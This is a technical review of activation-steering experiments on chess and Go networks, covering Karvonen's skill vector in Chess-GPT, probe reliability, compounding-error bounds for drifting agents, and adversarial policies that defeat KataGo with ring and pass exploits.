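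If the edit is too strong, the model writes illegal moves or random characters. Karvonen therefore kept only settings at which more than 98% of moves were legal. But at exactly 98%, a model would still make at least one illegal move in more than half of 40-move games, compared with about 8% for the unedited 16-layer model, whose moves were 99.8% legal. Part of an edit's effect could therefore come from illegal moves rather than weaker chess.

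He also tried a vector taken from the rating probe. With it, the best scores in games from random positions were 42.2% for the larger model and 24.7% for the smaller one, somewhat below those with the averaged vector. Subtracting the probe's vector weakened play more than subtracting the averaged one. In games from the normal starting position, it cut the larger model's score to 7.9%, compared with 11.9% for the averaged vector. The paper nevertheless describes the averaged vector as more successful in every skill test.

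### Scores over 5,000 games

The models played against Stockfish 16 at level 0, its weakest setting, with a search of 100,000 positions per move. Each model played 5,000 games under each condition, and a draw counted as half a win. Games began from the normal starting position in half of the conditions and after 20 random moves in the other half.

| Model and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
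|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From the normal start, adding the vector raised the larger model's score by 2.7 points, and subtracting it lowered the score by 57.7. Karvonen attributes the small gain to the training games, whose players have an average rating of 1690, above the model's own level. The model is already trained to predict moves by people who play better than it can, so pushing it towards even stronger players can improve its play only a little.

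The large drop is harder to interpret. In the 16-layer model, the edit for worse play covered three times as many layers as the edit for better play. Almost any large disturbance will make a player worse, and Karvonen did not compare the vector with random vectors of the same size. The floor on legal moves rules out complete breakdown, but a damaged model can still play legal, bad moves. The gains are more convincing evidence that the vector is related to skill, because random damage should rarely improve play.

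Two features of the set-up make the 2.7-point gain less certain than the larger effects. Karvonen reports the best result he found for each model and aim, although he says that a range of settings worked and that he did not search exhaustively. Reporting the best of several settings overstates an effect. Sandmann and colleagues avoided this by testing their chosen settings on separate puzzles. The baseline also depends on small details of the test. When an earlier test limited Stockfish's thinking time instead of the number of positions it searched, the unedited larger model scored 64%. That is 5.6 points lower than its score here, about twice the gain from the vector.

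The games also stopped at turn 90, because the models accept only 1,023 characters, or about 92 turns. Any side ahead by more than 100 centipawns in Stockfish's evaluation then won, and anything closer counted as a draw. A model that reaches a winning endgame but cannot finish it therefore gets full credit, and so does a weakened Stockfish. The effect on the scores depends on how many games reached turn 90, which an edit can change by making games shorter or longer.

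### Why random openings made the model play badly

Starting games with twenty random moves lowered the larger model's unedited score from 69.6% to 16.7%. In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen suggests that this happened because the model was trained to predict how a game continues, not to win it. A game that begins with random moves looks like a game between very weak players, so the most accurate prediction is more weak moves. Karvonen proposes this instead of the explanation that the model had only memorised typical games and could not play well in unfamiliar positions.

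He tested this by running the rating probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skilled. Adding the skill vector should then counteract the model's low estimate of the players' skill, and it raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

With the vector added, the larger model gained 26.5 points in games with random openings but only 2.7 in normal games, which supports his explanation. If the vector simply made the model stronger, the two gains should be about the same. Random openings also have roughly the same effect as subtracting the vector. The larger model scored 16.7% after a random opening and 11.9% after a normal one with the vector subtracted.

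The luck of the random positions can't explain the drop either. Some of those positions must be winning for one side before either player has made a choice, but this should pull both players' scores towards 50%. The 8-layer model's score was already close to 50% in normal games, and it fell to 15.7%.

The probe's 99.4% result is weaker evidence than it appears. Karvonen trained the probe on ordinary games with only two possible labels, so it could not classify a game as belonging to neither group and might label almost any strange game low-skilled. Accuracy was also 70% on untrained networks, so some of what the probe picks up does not depend on anything the model learned about chess.

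Another possible explanation is that the model processes unusual positions poorly and the vector helps by shifting the activations back towards those of ordinary games. Karvonen's results fit a mixture of the two explanations. The vector recovered about half of the larger model's loss (26.5 of 52.9 points) and 46% of the smaller model's. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, he says he cannot tell whether the vector failed to recover the rest because the models generalise poorly to such games or because the vector is too crude.

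A model that receives the players' ratings directly could help to separate the two explanations. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess language model that begins each game with an input vector for each player's rating. For a rating of k, this vector is

eₖ = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

so a rating of 500 gives the weak vector, 3000 the strong one, and 1750 the midpoint. Raising k moves the input along the line from weak to strong, much as a skill vector moves the activations, but Allie learned to use this input during training. If Allie still played badly after a random opening when both ratings were set to 2500, the unfamiliar positions would probably be to blame. If it played well, Karvonen's explanation would look much stronger.

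### How much a transcript reveals about the players

Karvonen's explanation holds only if earlier moves affect the model's next move even when the board position is the same. Later work on other models gives mixed evidence that they do.

Monroe and colleagues trained versions of Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2 that also predicts human moves, with and without access to earlier positions. A small version predicted 54.0% of moves correctly without earlier positions and 55.4% with the previous seven. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain. Most of the improvement came in games between low-rated players. Maia-3 already receives both players' ratings, so earlier positions must contain other useful information. This could be information about a particular player's weaknesses or something simpler, such as which piece the opponent has just moved.

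*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), a preprint about another chess language model, reports contrary evidence. Its statistical analysis found that the model's activations depend on the current position and not on the moves that led to it. If this were strictly true of Karvonen's models, two transcripts that reached the same position would produce the same estimate of skill. Random openings could still make the players look weak, but only because the resulting positions are strange. A direct test would compare the model's moves in the same position after two transcripts, one with sensible moves and one with pointless detours.

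Karvonen added the skill vector through a bias term, so the model applies it at every character of the transcript, including those that record the opponent's moves. When the model chooses a move, its attention heads draw on the activations at earlier characters, which also contain the vector. The edit could work by changing the choice of the next move, by making the game so far resemble one between strong players, or both. Applying the vector only at the characters where the model chooses its own move would help distinguish these explanations.

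This matters more as the game gets longer, because the number of edited characters keeps growing. Davis and Sukthankar found that the strength of an edit to a chess transformer should fall exponentially with input length to keep the output valid. Karvonen used a constant strength and reports that his vector worked at all stages of the game, even though he built it from turns 25 to 35. These findings may not conflict, because Davis and Sukthankar used probes to edit the model's representation of the board, and a vector for general skill may tolerate a constant strength better.

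### The opponent's moves as evidence of skill

The transcript contains both players' moves, so the opponent may influence the model's estimate of skill by playing well or badly. This is an inference from how the model works, and Karvonen did not test it. Online players usually face opponents with similar ratings, so in the training data one player's blunders suggest that the other is weak too. Against an opponent that blunders often or plays odd moves, the model may lower its estimate and play worse, which would work against a vector meant to raise its skill.

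This can be written with the moves aₜ and bₜ from the first section. If the model's estimate at turn t is r, then

r = g(a₀, b₀, …, aₜ₋₁, bₜ₋₁) + kα

where g is the estimate from the transcript, α is the strength of the vector, and k is how far each unit of strength shifts the estimate. The opponent's moves b affect g, so they can raise or lower r even when they lead to a position the model would handle equally well.

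But a lower estimate does not necessarily make the vector less useful. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen rates his best model at about 1500 Elo. Suppose the model plays at the level it estimates from the game, but never above 1500, and the vector raises the estimate by 200. The other numbers in this table are also hypothetical.

| Game | Estimate from the transcript | Unedited level | Level with the vector | Gain |
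|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 1,700 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Opponent blunders often | 1,450 | 1,450 | 1,500 | 50 |
| Random opening | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |

The opponent's blunders make the unedited model play worse, so the vector can help more. Under the same assumptions, subtracting the vector strongly enough would greatly lower the model's score in normal games. Karvonen's scores roughly follow this pattern, although his models gained a little in normal games, where these assumptions imply no gain. Other explanations could also produce the pattern.

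The model's own moves are also part of the transcript. If an edit makes the model blunder, the transcript then shows weaker play, which may lead the model to play even worse. This feedback could contribute to the large effect of subtracting the vector. A position test on transcripts from the unedited model would miss it, because the earlier moves in those transcripts were made without the edit.

A simple check would be to run the rating probe during the games and see whether its estimate falls after the opponent's blunders. The experimenter would first have to subtract the skill vector's own contribution, because the vector pushes the activations in the direction the probe reads. If the remaining estimate does fall, an opponent could play strange moves on purpose to weaken the model. But the opponent controls only half of the moves, and strange moves usually damage its own position.

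### Weak play with the knowledge intact

Karvonen's explanation also assumes that a model can contain more chess knowledge than its moves suggest. The best evidence for this comes from *Playing Dumb*, in which Jiao and colleagues studied Maia-2. Because Maia-2 takes a single position and the rating as input, the study can show what happens inside a model that is imitating a weak player, but not that a model infers skill from a transcript.

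They considered whether, at low ratings, Maia-2 represents the important features of a position less clearly, or represents them just as clearly but uses them less when choosing a move. To distinguish these possibilities, they collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating, and keeps choosing it at all ratings above that. A blunder here is a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

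Their concept probes were about 96% accurate, with an average standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the model represents the concepts in nearly the same way at both ratings. This favours the second possibility, at least for simple concepts that depend only on the current position, such as forks, pins and poorly defended pieces. The probes did not cover the ability to plan several moves ahead.

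Jiao and colleagues tried to improve Maia-2's moves by amplifying the sparse autoencoder features most closely associated with a concept. For each concept and rating, they chose the number of features and the amplification strength using training positions, then measured the results on other positions. In a second experiment, they retrained only the output layer that turns the activations into moves. This shows how much information the unedited activations already contain, but it is not an activation edit because it changes the weights. The table gives the share of best moves.

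| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unedited | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Random features had little effect, so the gain in the lowest band depends on choosing relevant ones. The retrained layer did much better than the relevant features, finding 80.0% of the best moves in the lowest band even when it was trained only on activations from the highest rating. The activations for a weak player therefore contain most of the information Maia-2 needs to find the strong move. This makes it more plausible that Karvonen's models were also playing below their ability after random openings.

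These tests all used individual positions, and the results might not carry over to full games. For each concept, the researchers kept only positions in which the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating because its move failed to deal with it. Playing a full game would require deciding before every move which concept mattered, if any. A wrong choice can make play worse. When Jiao and colleagues applied an output layer trained on one concept to positions involving others, it did worse on average than the unedited model at all but the lowest ratings.

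Karvonen's vector is cruder but needs no such choice, so he could leave it on for 5,000 games. Maia-2 would help test the inference about opponents because it has separate inputs for the player's and the opponent's ratings. Jiao and colleagues always set the two to the same value. Lowering only the opponent's rating would show whether that makes Maia-2 play worse.

### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of Karvonen's skill experiment or a later full-game test of a steering vector in chess. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* cites his result, but its experiments edit the model's internal board and measure how much probability the model gives to legal moves in single positions. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those based on sparse autoencoders. The edits worked best in layers before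 the ones where the probes were most accurate, so the layer where a property is easiest to read is not necessarily the best place to change it. Karvonen's rating probe was most accurate at the final layer, and his best settings always included several earlier layers.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) tests a chess language model in full games, though without activation edits. The model combines experts that specialise in the play of individual masters. It plays 100 games against each of Stockfish's levels from 0 to 5, with the sides swapping colours, and the researchers also report the share of games it completes without an illegal move. A hundred games per level are too few to reliably detect an effect as small as Karvonen's 2.7 points, but using six levels shows whether a result depends on the opponent's strength. Karvonen has released his code, models and data, so other researchers could test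 his vector in the same way without training a new model.

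## How edited agents drift into unfamiliar positions

An edited agent can reach unfamiliar positions through its own moves, whereas Karvonen had to start games with random moves to put his models in such positions. The policy and value heads are less reliable there because they have had less training on these positions, and the steering vector may be less reliable too. The next altered move is therefore harder to predict than the first, and it may lead to an even less familiar position.

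It may seem odd that a steering vector can become unreliable, since its numbers never change. But its effect also depends on the position. For a small edit, the change in the network's score for a move m is approximately

αv · gₘ(s)

where gₘ(s) is the gradient of that score with respect to the activations in position s. The gradient is different in every position. A researcher chooses v because it has the right effect on average over a particular set of positions, such as the 10,000 from engine games that Sandmann and colleagues used. In other positions the product may be close to zero or have the opposite sign.

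Leela learned from a huge number of self-play games, so it may play well even in many positions unlike the 10,000 used to derive the vector. The first sign of drift could then be that the edit stops having its intended effect while the agent still plays sensible moves.

### The compounding-error bound

The same problem arises in imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded decisions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a robot's small errors take it into situations that rarely appear in the expert's demonstrations, where it makes further errors.

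The classical bound on the damage appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, who credit it to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and the copy differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. The total cost J then satisfies

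J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) briefly explains why the loss grows with the square of the number of steps, T. If the agent errs with probability ε at each step, the probability that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). An agent that never recovers loses 1 on that step and on every remaining step, for a total of T − t + 1. For small ε, the expected loss is about εT²/2. With an error rate of 1%, the expected loss is 7.2 over 40 steps and 25.3 over 80. If each error affected only one step, it would be 0.4 and 0.8.

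The bound applies to an edit if we treat the unedited agent as the expert and let ε be the share of moves that the edit changes in the unedited agent's own games. Unlike in the robot's task, only the final result counts in chess and Go. Against the same opponent, the edited and unedited agents play identical games until the first changed move. The probability of such a move is at most εT, so the average score can change by at most εT. The bound on the number of bad moves therefore grows with the square of T, while the bound on the change in score grows only in proportion to T. For an edit that changes 1% of moves over 40 turns, the limit is 0.4 points per game. For one that changes 30%, the limit passes a full point by the fourth turn and is no longer useful.

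Both limits are worst cases. They assume that every changed move could be a disaster, when many are harmless and some are improvements. Ross and colleagues also give a bound for tasks in which the expert could recover from a mistake:

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the copy itself encounters, and u is the largest loss a single error can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If an edit changes one move in ten and no changed move lowers the expected score by more than 2 percentage points, the total loss over 40 turns is at most 8 points. But the researcher has to measure both quantities in the edited agent's own games.

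### What changes when an opponent chooses half the moves

A robot's surroundings do not usually try to confuse it. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, studied agents that copy expert play in two-player zero-sum games. Their bound on exploitability contains a coefficient that compares how often each position occurs in the expert games with how often it would occur if one player switched to a best response to the copy. The simplest form of the idea is

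average error in the game ≤ C × average error on the test positions

where C is the largest factor by which the opponent makes any position more common. Suppose an edit causes mistakes only in one kind of position, which makes up 0.1% of the test set. The measured error rate is then at most 0.1%. An opponent who steers the game so that 20% of the agent's decisions come from such positions raises the error rate to as much as 20%, and C is 200.

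If the opponent can reach positions that never occur in the expert games, C is infinite and the bound gives no protection. Freihaut and colleagues proved that for any method that learns only from recorded games, there is a game in which the learned agent remains exploitable even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the rules. With a single agent, by contrast, copying works well given enough data. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that a copy can match the expert exactly in every position the expert visits and still be highly exploitable in the others. An edited agent whose moves are unchanged in a million test positions could therefore still lose to an opponent who steers it into different ones.

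These proofs use specially constructed games, so they show that the effect is possible, not how often it happens in chess or Go. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) found a milder version in small grid games, where copies of an expert were less exploitable when the expert's games covered more of the possible positions.

The opponent can also return the game to familiar positions, often unintentionally. If an edit makes White exchange bishops a few moves early and Black has only one sensible way to recapture, the players may soon reach the same position as they would have without the edit. Forced sequences limit drift because neither side has much choice. An opponent that plays ordinary moves may also limit drift, because such moves tend to lead to familiar positions.

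### Opponents that lead chess models into errors

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how an opponent's choice of moves affects a network's reliability, though they did not edit any models. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, they trained 24 chess language models with 86 million parameters each, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three of the sets contained random legal games, and three contained games played by humans or engines.

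Each model played Black and always chose its most likely move. The games started from 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's own training games. White then played only legal moves, chosen by one of five rules. The model failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The table shows the results for the model trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token (usually a square).

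| How White chose its moves | Failed games | Illegal move | Wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own preferred move | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| The move the model considered least likely | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% |
| The move that most confused a board probe | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% |
| The move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% |

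The last two columns come from a separate breakdown, and in the second and third rows they add up to far less than the total, so the 67% for random moves is hard to interpret. Illegal moves alone give a clearer ranking, from 6.0% when White plays the model's preferred moves to 44.5% when White tries to provoke an error.

On unseen games from its training distribution, 99.86% of this model's moves were legal. If errors were equally likely on every move, it would make an illegal move in about 7% of games in which it moved 50 times. The rates in the first two rows are close to this, as expected for a model trained on random games. White's choice of moves explains the much higher rates in the third and fifth rows. Choosing the least likely moves leads to unusual positions, but choosing moves that provoke errors raises the rate more. Finding those moves requires access to the model's probabilities,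 which an ordinary opponent does not have.

Models trained on large sets of human or engine games seemed much safer. Against the next-token model trained on 16 million Lichess games, even the provoking rule succeeded in fewer than 40% of games. Balogh and Jelasity then replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones.

| White's rule | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
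| The model's preferred move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Least likely move | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Most likely to provoke an illegal reply | about 38% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

Most of the failures in the first row, which covers familiar games, were wrong endings, so that row is a poor guide to how well the model follows the rules. In the other three rows, failures rise steadily with the length of the random opening. This rise is hard to explain as imitation of weak players, which is Karvonen's explanation for his models' weak play after random openings. All the training games were legal, so imitating a weak player should not produce illegal moves. It might produce some wrong endings, because about 70% of the Lichess games ended early, usually after a serious blunder.

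Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the Lichess model seemed reliable because it predicts good moves as well as legal ones, which keeps its games close to those in the training data. If so, an edit that makes the model play strange or weak moves could lead it into positions unlike those in the training data, where it may be less reliable, though no one has tested this.

An edit that makes games longer could also cause errors, even if the pieces are in ordinary places. The training games lasted at most 150 moves, counting both sides, and many of the models suddenly became unreliable beyond that point.

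### When the probe sees the right board

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the boards that probes read from the models determine the models' moves, and concluded that they have little causal role in most of the models. In the first table, the moves White chose to confuse the probe made it less accurate but caused fewer failures than random moves did. When these moves did lead the model into an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 14% of the time, so the probe usually had enough of the board right to rule it out.

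Training a model and its probe together raised the probe's accuracy on the random-game model from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the provoking rule still caused failures in 97.6% of games. The gradients for predicting the board and for predicting the next token were nearly at right angles, so changing the activations to improve one prediction would have little immediate effect on the other.

This is consistent with Karvonen's piece deletions, which changed most of the moves they were meant to change. Balogh and Jelasity used probes only at the final layer, where the network may already have used its internal representation of the board to choose a move. Karvonen's edits to single layers also worked much better in the middle of the network than at the end. A probe-based edit at the final layer might change the probe's output without changing the move.

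A researcher cannot check whether an edit has worked by using the same probe that supplied the edit's direction. Subtracting the probe's direction for a pawn will almost inevitably make that probe classify the pawn as missing, whether or not the rest of the network is affected. A change in the agent's moves is better evidence. The researcher should also look for this change in positions from the edited agent's games, because a direction that affects moves in ordinary positions may not affect them once the game has drifted into unfamiliar positions.

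### Chess960 and other unfamiliar positions

Chess960 keeps the normal rules but shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so memorised openings are of little use. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* to test whether a network still represents strategic concepts in an unfamiliar setting. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search but, according to the paper, drops closer to amateur level in Chess960.

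In one study, researchers trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre and strong squares for knights, on positions from standard chess, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by players rated above 2200. The paper's abstract reports a drop in accuracy of 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. One type of probe finds a sparse direction for each concept, which is the object most similar to a steering vector. Its average accuracy fell from 82% to 74%.

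For three of the six concepts, a direction fitted to Chess960 positions did no better than the one from standard chess. The training set was small, but this suggests that the original directions were still fairly good and that Chess960 positions are harder to classify by any method. Depth in the network mattered more, with accuracy typically 70–85% in the early layers and only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. These experiments measured how well the directions identify concepts, not the effect of adding them to the activations.

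In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three versions of a small language model to give the best move in a position and tested them on 300 checkmate puzzles. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, the version trained on both puzzles and engine games 99.5%, and the version trained only on engine games 28.3%. Tang takes this as evidence that the kind of training positions largely determines whether a model can make legal moves. But the games-only version saw only 54,681 positions, about 240 times fewer than the puzzle-only version, so the difference may be mostly due to the amount of data.

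Some networks still play well in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, also trained a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. It consistently chose legal moves in situations very unlike its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. An edited agent may therefore still play competently in unfamiliar positions, particularly if it is a large network with varied training. But all of this evidence comes from unedited networks, so we can infer little from it about how well a steering vector works in such positions.

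### Measuring drift

A researcher can measure how far the edited agent's games depart from the unedited agent's by comparing the probabilities of their moves. Let P′ and P be the probabilities that the edited and unedited agents produce a particular game against the same opponent. Then

ln(P′ / P) = Σₜ ln[π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The opponent's move probabilities cancel, so the researcher doesn't need to know them. The average of this sum over the edited agent's games, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of games. Pinsker's inequality implies that the edit can change the average score against this opponent by at most √(D/2). If D is 0.02, for example, the limit is 0.1 points per game. This bound works only for agents that choose moves at random according to their probabilities. If the unedited agent always plays its top choice, D becomes infinite as soon as one move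 changes.

D does not measure how strange the opponent's moves are. To measure this, the researcher can use the unedited model's probabilities for the opponent's moves to compute the average of −ln π(bₜ | position), which is high when the moves are unlikely. Unlikely moves do not always cause more failures, since after familiar openings, the least likely moves led the Lichess model into fewer failures than random moves did.

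Distance in activation space measures how unusual the position is for the network, however it came about. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on the positions used to fit the steering vector, the distance of a new activation h is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to shifts in directions where activations normally vary little. The activations should come from running the unedited network on the edited agent's positions. Otherwise the steering vector itself adds to the distance. The comparison should also use positions from the same stage of the game, because an ordinary endgame looks unusual next to a set of openings.

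Measuring probe error at each move may show when the network starts to represent the board less accurately. The rules give the true board after every move, so this requires no extra labels. But Balogh and Jelasity found that probes become less accurate at locating pieces as ordinary games progress, while overall accuracy stays high because more squares are empty. For the random-game model, overall accuracy was 95.5%, but accuracy on squares with pieces was 88.1%. A fair test would use accuracy on squares with pieces and compare edited and unedited games at the same move number. Even then, an increase in probe error might have no effect on the moves.

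These measures alone don't show whether drift makes the edit less reliable. To test this, a researcher could group positions from the edited agent's games by activation distance, run the agent with and without the edit on each position, and compare the edit's effect across groups. If the effect weakens or changes sign as the distance grows, the vector does not generalize well to unfamiliar positions.

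DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm proposed by Ross and colleagues, offers a possible remedy. The learner acts, an expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. For a steering vector, the equivalent would be to play games with the edited agent, add the resulting positions to the original set, and fit the vector again. The researcher would have to repeat this several times because each new vector leads to different positions. Even then, the vector might fail against an opponent who leads the game into positions unlike those in the set.

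## Opponents that look for the weakness an edit creates

Researchers have trained opponents that lead Go programs, including some much stronger than any human, into positions the programs evaluate incorrectly. None of those programs had edited activations. But one team also changed a program's behaviour without retraining it, then trained new opponents against the changed version. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing an activation edit against an opponent that adapts to it.

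### Training against a frozen agent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022, revised 2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that learned to beat KataGo, whose weights were frozen. They call the opponent the adversary and KataGo the victim. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights.

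KataGo learned by playing itself, while the adversary learned by playing KataGo. The adversary trained only on positions where it was its own turn to move, because it had to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary's tree search also predicts the opponent's replies differently from ordinary tree search. The adversary follows the normal selection rule at its own turns in the tree, but at KataGo's turns it samples a move from the probabilities that KataGo's policy head outputs. The search therefore explores the replies KataGo is likely to make, including its mistakes.

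This method exactly predicts a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates one that does. A second method, which takes more compute, runs KataGo's own search at each of KataGo's turns. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, an early adversary won 15% of its games with the first method and 88% with the second.

A new adversary with random weights would lose every game against a strong victim, which would make learning slow. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it won more than half of its games. After the adversary reached the strongest version, they raised that version's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The table shows the final adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, with the adversary using 600 visits per move.

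| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by about 12 points either way, but even the low end is above half.

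Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo, and the adversary still played Go poorly. After more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a beginner, beat it. The adversary therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time to estimate exploitability. Their estimates converge to the exact value in small games, where that value is known. Wang and colleagues report that the Timbers opponent won 90% of its Go games against a private copy of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. The Timbers method was much less successful in chess, so the Go results may not carry over.

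*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, with a separate opponent for each seat. A small network was enough because the agent was frozen. The paper treats the result as a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. The Go results are lower bounds for the same reason.

### A ring of stones

The adversary beats KataGo by capturing a large group of stones that forms a closed ring. It first builds a small group that looks dead, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. In one game, it began the encirclement at move 74, and just before move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring with a move that a human beginner might find. For most of the game, KataGo's value head typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99%, often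 until one move before the capture.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information keeps circling, so the network may count the same liberties several times and judge the group to be very safe.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the failure in KataGo's activations. They made pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, so that the ring is closed in one and broken in the other, while the best move and the safety of every group stay the same. The activations for the two positions are fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differ across the whole board. The same channels stand out when the researchers run a single ring position through versions of KataGo from before and after its developer began training it on such positions, but not when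 they move a stone in a position where the ring is already broken.

This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change the channels and observe the effect on the move. The two versions of KataGo also begin to diverge several layers earlier, so the channels may just carry forward an error the network has already made. The paper suggests the channels as a place for targeted interventions, but nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment of editing their activations.

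More search helps KataGo to some extent. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But with further training against deeper searches, the adversary learned to set longer traps. The average distance from KataGo's last chance to win to the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games lost at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

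### A patch that moved the weakness

The ring was the second weakness Wang and colleagues found. Their first adversary made KataGo pass too early. Under the rules KataGo trained on, the game ends when both players pass in a row, and stones that a human would count as dead can still stop the area around them from counting as territory. The adversary took one corner and left such stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it owned everything outside that corner, and the adversary then passed too and won.

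The adversary won 99.9% of games with this strategy, which it learned using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

The researchers then patched KataGo with a fixed rule that forbids passing unless the only other legal moves would fill territory it cannot lose. They did not change the weights, and they removed the pass after the tree search finished. The patched version won 45.6% of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 46.1% with 2,048 visits per move, a drop of about 30 Elo. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

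A new adversary, trained the same way against the patched KataGo, found the ring. Another adversary, which started from an early version of KataGo instead of random weights, found a weakness that the patch had created. The weakness involves a seki, a standoff in which two groups share their last liberties and whoever fills one first loses their stones. Both players should leave it alone and eventually pass. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it played into the seki. In one position this turned a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5.

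| Weakness | Unpatched KataGo | Patched KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Passing too early | Loses 99.9% of games (no search) | Wins every game |
| Ring | Loses 97.3% (4,096 visits) | Loses 95.7% (4,096 visits) |
| Seki | Beats the adversary | Loses consistently |

The patch removed one weakness, left a second almost untouched and added a third. Games between the two versions showed only a loss of about 30 Elo. The researchers found the third weakness only because they trained another opponent.

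### Defences that hold until someone retrains the opponent

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The adversary lost all 400 games against the May 2023 network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about 50% more computation. It won 47% of its games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8% as it adapted to the new version.

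Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in this way in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own training on collected attack positions, which had continued into 2024. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points at each layer, while a transformer can connect distant points directly. If the ring weakness came from the convolutions, the transformer should not have it.

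| Defence | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Cost of the adversary, as a share of the victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Collected positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
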